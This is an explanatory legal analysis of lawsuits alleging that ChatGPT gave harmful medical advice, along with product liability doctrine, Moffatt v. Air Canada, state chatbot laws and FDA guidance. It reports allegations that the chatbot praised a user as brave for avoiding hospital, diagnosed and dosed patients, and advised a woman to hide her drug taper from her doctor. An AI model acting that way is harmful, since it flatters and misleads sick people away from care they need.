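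Winters began using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, in June 2024, after two years of health problems that doctors had largely dismissed. When he asked about a numb thigh that October, the chatbot told him when to seek care and advised him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that such reminders became rarer as he used it more. By the following summer, ChatGPT was recommending supplement doses and approving a combination of two antidepressants.

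In June 2025 he had sudden dizzy spells, one of which forced him to abandon a sermon. An emergency crew judged him stable, and he went home to rest in a recliner. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and assured him he was right to stay reclined. It mixed this advice with religious language. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". An ambulance took him to hospital on 13 July with massive clots in both lungs, hours after ChatGPT had described tenderness in his groin as probably nothing dangerous.

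Winters survived, but he says he lost his job, his ministry and his home (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*).

### The claims and the state of the case

Winters makes eight claims. Four allege that GPT-4o was defective or carelessly designed, or came without adequate warnings. A fifth alleges that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence. The others concern unfair business practices, invasion of privacy, and the alleged role of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in rushing the model's safety tests.

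He wants damages and several court orders. One would pause OpenAI's health products until independent auditors found them safe. Another would make ChatGPT refuse all requests for diagnosis or treatment, which would also take help away from people who have no doctor. A third would make ChatGPT end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate care.

OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff reports in *AI in Health Care* that the court has added Winters' case to *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a group of suits that a judge ordered coordinated in February. Coordination lets one judge handle questions the suits share, but it doesn't decide the suits. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled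 on the merits of Winters' claims.

Parts of the complaint seem to come from earlier suits. It relies on a statute about claims that pass to a dead person's heirs, although Winters is alive. It also argues that consumers would not expect a chatbot to encourage delusions, although he does not allege that this happened. His lawyers can probably correct these errors.

### Two more suits

CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state. He was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he started consulting ChatGPT. He alleges that it helped him choose medicines, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor.

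In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. According to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), they allege that GPT-4o gave her a plan to stop taking her seizure-prevention drug, lamotrigine, over about 25 days and advised her not to tell her doctor. She died in February, and the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said she had used an older version that was no longer available.

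All three suits concern a general chatbot run by the company that built it, so they are relevant to a firm that fine-tunes another company's model only where the same legal question would arise.

### Is the answer a product or a service?

If a chatbot's answer is a product, the chatbot's maker can be strictly liable for a defect, which means liable even if it took all reasonable care. If the answer is a service, the injured person normally has to prove that the provider was careless. Winters argues for liability on both grounds.

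Courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked using a reference book. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product under product liability law, and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product. A chatbot that tells a patient whether to go to hospital looks more like a chart than a book, because the patient uses it to make a specific decision.

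In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, over the death of a 14-year-old user. She ruled that the claims could rest on defects in the app's design but not on the ideas its messages expressed. The company and Google have reportedly settled with five families, so that case is unlikely to produce a verdict. For Winters, the disappearing reminders are plausibly a design defect, while the wrong diagnosis is closer to expression. The distinction would be harder to apply to a fine-tuned model, because choosing the training examples is a design decision that shapes what the chatbot says.

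McGuireWoods (2025), another law firm, called these theories untested in December 2025, and a later ruling has not changed that. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a different suit against OpenAI. According to Hagens Berman, which represents the plaintiff, OpenAI had asked the court to defer to a related case, so the judge did not have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

### What duty does an unlicensed adviser owe?

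California forbids practising medicine without a licence. Under a rule called negligence per se, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if the defendant broke a law, the breach caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim was among the people the law was meant to protect. The defendant then has to show that it took proper care.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* describes a suit filed against OpenAI before Winters's, with a similar claim about recommended drug doses. OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT supplies information, as a medical website does, and that the licensing law was written for people. That reply is fairly strong for a general explanation of dizziness, but weaker if the chatbot named one man's illness and planned his recovery.

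Even if OpenAI broke the licensing law, Winters must still show that bad advice hurt him, because someone without a licence can give good advice. He also relies on a newer California law that bars AI systems from implying that a licensed person is giving the advice. That law took effect in January 2026, nearly six months after his embolism, so it probably can't help him much.

### Did the advice cause the harm?

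An injured user has to prove that the advice changed what they did and that this caused the injury. Conversation logs can help prove the first point. In the Wan case, the logs contain at least 158 questions about concerns with reducing the drug and only occasional advice to talk to doctors, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026).

The second link is harder, because sick people can come to harm whatever advice they get. Suppose that a share $p_1$ of similar patients suffer an injury after following the bad advice, and a share $p_0$ would suffer it anyway. If the advice never prevents the injury, the probability that it caused a particular patient's injury is

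$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

If 20 patients in 1,000 are injured with the advice and 5 in 1,000 without it, the probability that the advice caused a given patient's injury is 75%. If the figures are 8 and 5, it is under 38%. Civil courts usually ask whether the advice more likely than not caused the injury, so on statistics alone the advice must have more than doubled the risk. Real cases also depend on evidence about the individual patient.

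Winters has such evidence. His doctors concluded that the embolism came from lack of movement, which supports his complaint about being told to stay in the recliner. But they also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, he already had clots before ChatGPT told him to rest, and his better argument is that ChatGPT delayed the diagnosis. OpenAI can answer that an emergency crew had seen him and found him stable, and that the dizziness would have kept him in the chair anyway.

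Wan's parents face a similar difficulty. The drug's label advises reducing the dose over at least two weeks, so a 25-day plan was not obviously too fast, although the parents allege that ChatGPT later sped it up. The advice to hide the plan from her doctor may be more damaging to OpenAI, because a doctor who knew about the plan could have watched for seizures and stopped the reduction.

A California jury can also divide the blame. Winters' wife is a nurse, and people around him urged him to see a doctor. If a jury put his damages at $1 million but held him 30% responsible, he would receive $700,000.

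### Warnings, terms of use and an airline's chatbot

OpenAI displayed a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Winters calls this inadequate. The notice covered errors, but not the risk that the chatbot might discourage him from seeking care or give fewer reminders during long use. In general, a warning protects a company better if it names the danger that hurt the user and if the product doesn't later contradict it.

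Terms of use have a similar weakness, because a court may give little weight to a rule that forbids what a product's maker invites people to do. Winters' lawyers report that OpenAI changed its policies in October 2025 to forbid personalised medical advice without a licensed professional. Three months later it launched ChatGPT Health, which it describes as supporting medical care, not replacing it.

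Courts will not enforce some waivers, however clearly they are written. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), a hospital required a patient to sign away his right to sue for negligence before it admitted him. The California Supreme Court refused to enforce the agreement because people who need medical care cannot bargain over such terms. A hospital that required patients to sign the same waiver before using its chatbot could expect them to make a similar argument.

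The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how simple a claim can be when the harm is only financial. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. The tribunal awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

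The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada does not bind other Canadian courts or any American court. Causation was also easy to show, because Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer when he bought his ticket, and his loss was the difference between two fares. Still, a clinic is in some ways closer to Air Canada than to OpenAI, because it puts a chatbot on its own website to answer questions about its own field. A link to the correct guideline may not excuse a wrong answer from the clinic's chatbot.

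### If a clinic had fine-tuned the model

Winters' lawyers allege that GPT-4o reached him unchanged from OpenAI's release. Strict liability normally requires the product to have been defective when it left the defendant's control. If Winters had used a clinic's fine-tuned chatbot, the supplier would blame the clinic's training for the defect, and the clinic would blame the base model. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models could help settle the dispute.

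The clinic might fare better on the question of whether it provides a product or a service, because American courts generally treat hospitals as service providers, not as sellers of the products they use. But a clinic owes its patients professional care, and ArentFox Schiff warns that institutions must supervise the AI tools they authorise and that clinicians who simply approve the output may be negligent. The clinic would also find it harder than OpenAI to argue that it did not intend the model for medical use. A company that sells a fine-tuned symptom checker to the public would have the same problem, without the protection hospitals get as service providers.

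California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault.

If an injured patient sued, the clinic would need measurements of its error rate to show a jury that it had been careful. A cautious lawyer might still advise against measuring it, since the patient's lawyers could demand the results. That worry is reasonable, because Winters' lawyers use OpenAI's own 2024 admission that over-reliance and medical uses needed more research. Test results are most damaging when they reveal a fault that the clinic then failed to fix.

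### State laws on health and therapy chatbots

Lawsuits come after an injury, whereas several states now regulate chatbots in advance. Utah and Illinois passed laws on mental health chatbots and AI therapy in 2025. California has three relevant laws: AB 3030 on messages to patients, AB 489 on implied medical licences, and SB 243 on companion chatbots. These are their main rules as enacted:

| Law | Who must comply | Main rule | Who enforces it |
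|---|---|---|---|
| Utah, HB 452 (May 2025) | Companies offering mental health chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is AI; do not sell users' health data, with some exceptions | State consumer protection division |
| Illinois, HB 1806 (August 2025) | Anyone offering therapy | No therapy by AI; licensed therapists may use AI for limited support | State licensing department, with fines of up to $10,000 |
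| California, AB 3030 (January 2025) | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' practices | Label AI messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person | Health regulators and medical boards |
| California, AB 489 (January 2026) | Developers and deployers | Do not imply that a licensed professional is giving the advice | Licensing boards |
| California, SB 243 (January 2026) | Operators of companion chatbots | Disclose AI where users could be misled; have a procedure for suicidal users | Injured users, who can sue |

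States are still adding rules. ArentFox Schiff lists new statutes in Delaware and Tennessee, so a deployer has to check the current law in every state where it has users.

Winters knew that he was using ChatGPT, so telling him that he was talking to AI would not have helped. California's rule for clinics is more useful because it also gives patients a way to reach a person. In a chat, the AI label must stay visible throughout, unlike the reminders that Winters says faded. The rule does not apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. That exemption makes sense only if the professional reviews the message carefully, but physicians often follow wrong advice from a model.

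Illinois has the strictest law. A company could not offer Therabot there as a therapist that works alone, even if a large trial showed that it was safe. Educational material that does not claim to be therapy is exempt, so a scripted programme like Body Positive might remain legal. The ban protects people from untested products, but developers cannot get permission by producing good evidence.

Utah instead gives a company a defence against certain claims if it files a written policy with the state and follows it. The policy must cover matters such as testing, the involvement of licensed therapists, and how users can report harm. The defence gives companies a reason to test, which a disclosure rule alone does not. None of the five laws requires a deployer to tell users how often its chatbot is wrong.

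### When the FDA treats advice as a medical device

Federal law exempts some medical decision-support software from regulation as a device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explained how it interprets the exemption in revised guidance in January 2026. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must use the kind of medical information clinicians normally work with. It must also advise a health care professional, not a patient, and let that professional review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

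The FDA had previously held that software offering a single recommendation fell outside the exemption. Under the revision, it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

Software that advises patients still falls outside the exemption. It counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against many low-risk products. A chatbot that encourages people to sleep more is a good candidate for that leniency, unlike one that decides who needs an ambulance. FDA advisers have also been considering how the agency should regulate generative AI for mental health.

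Whether software needs the FDA's permission therefore depends heavily on what its maker says it is for. OpenAI can say that ChatGPT is a general tool that does not replace doctors. But a clinic that trains a model on triage notes and invites patients to enter their symptoms has declared a medical purpose, so it may need permission before patients use the chatbot.
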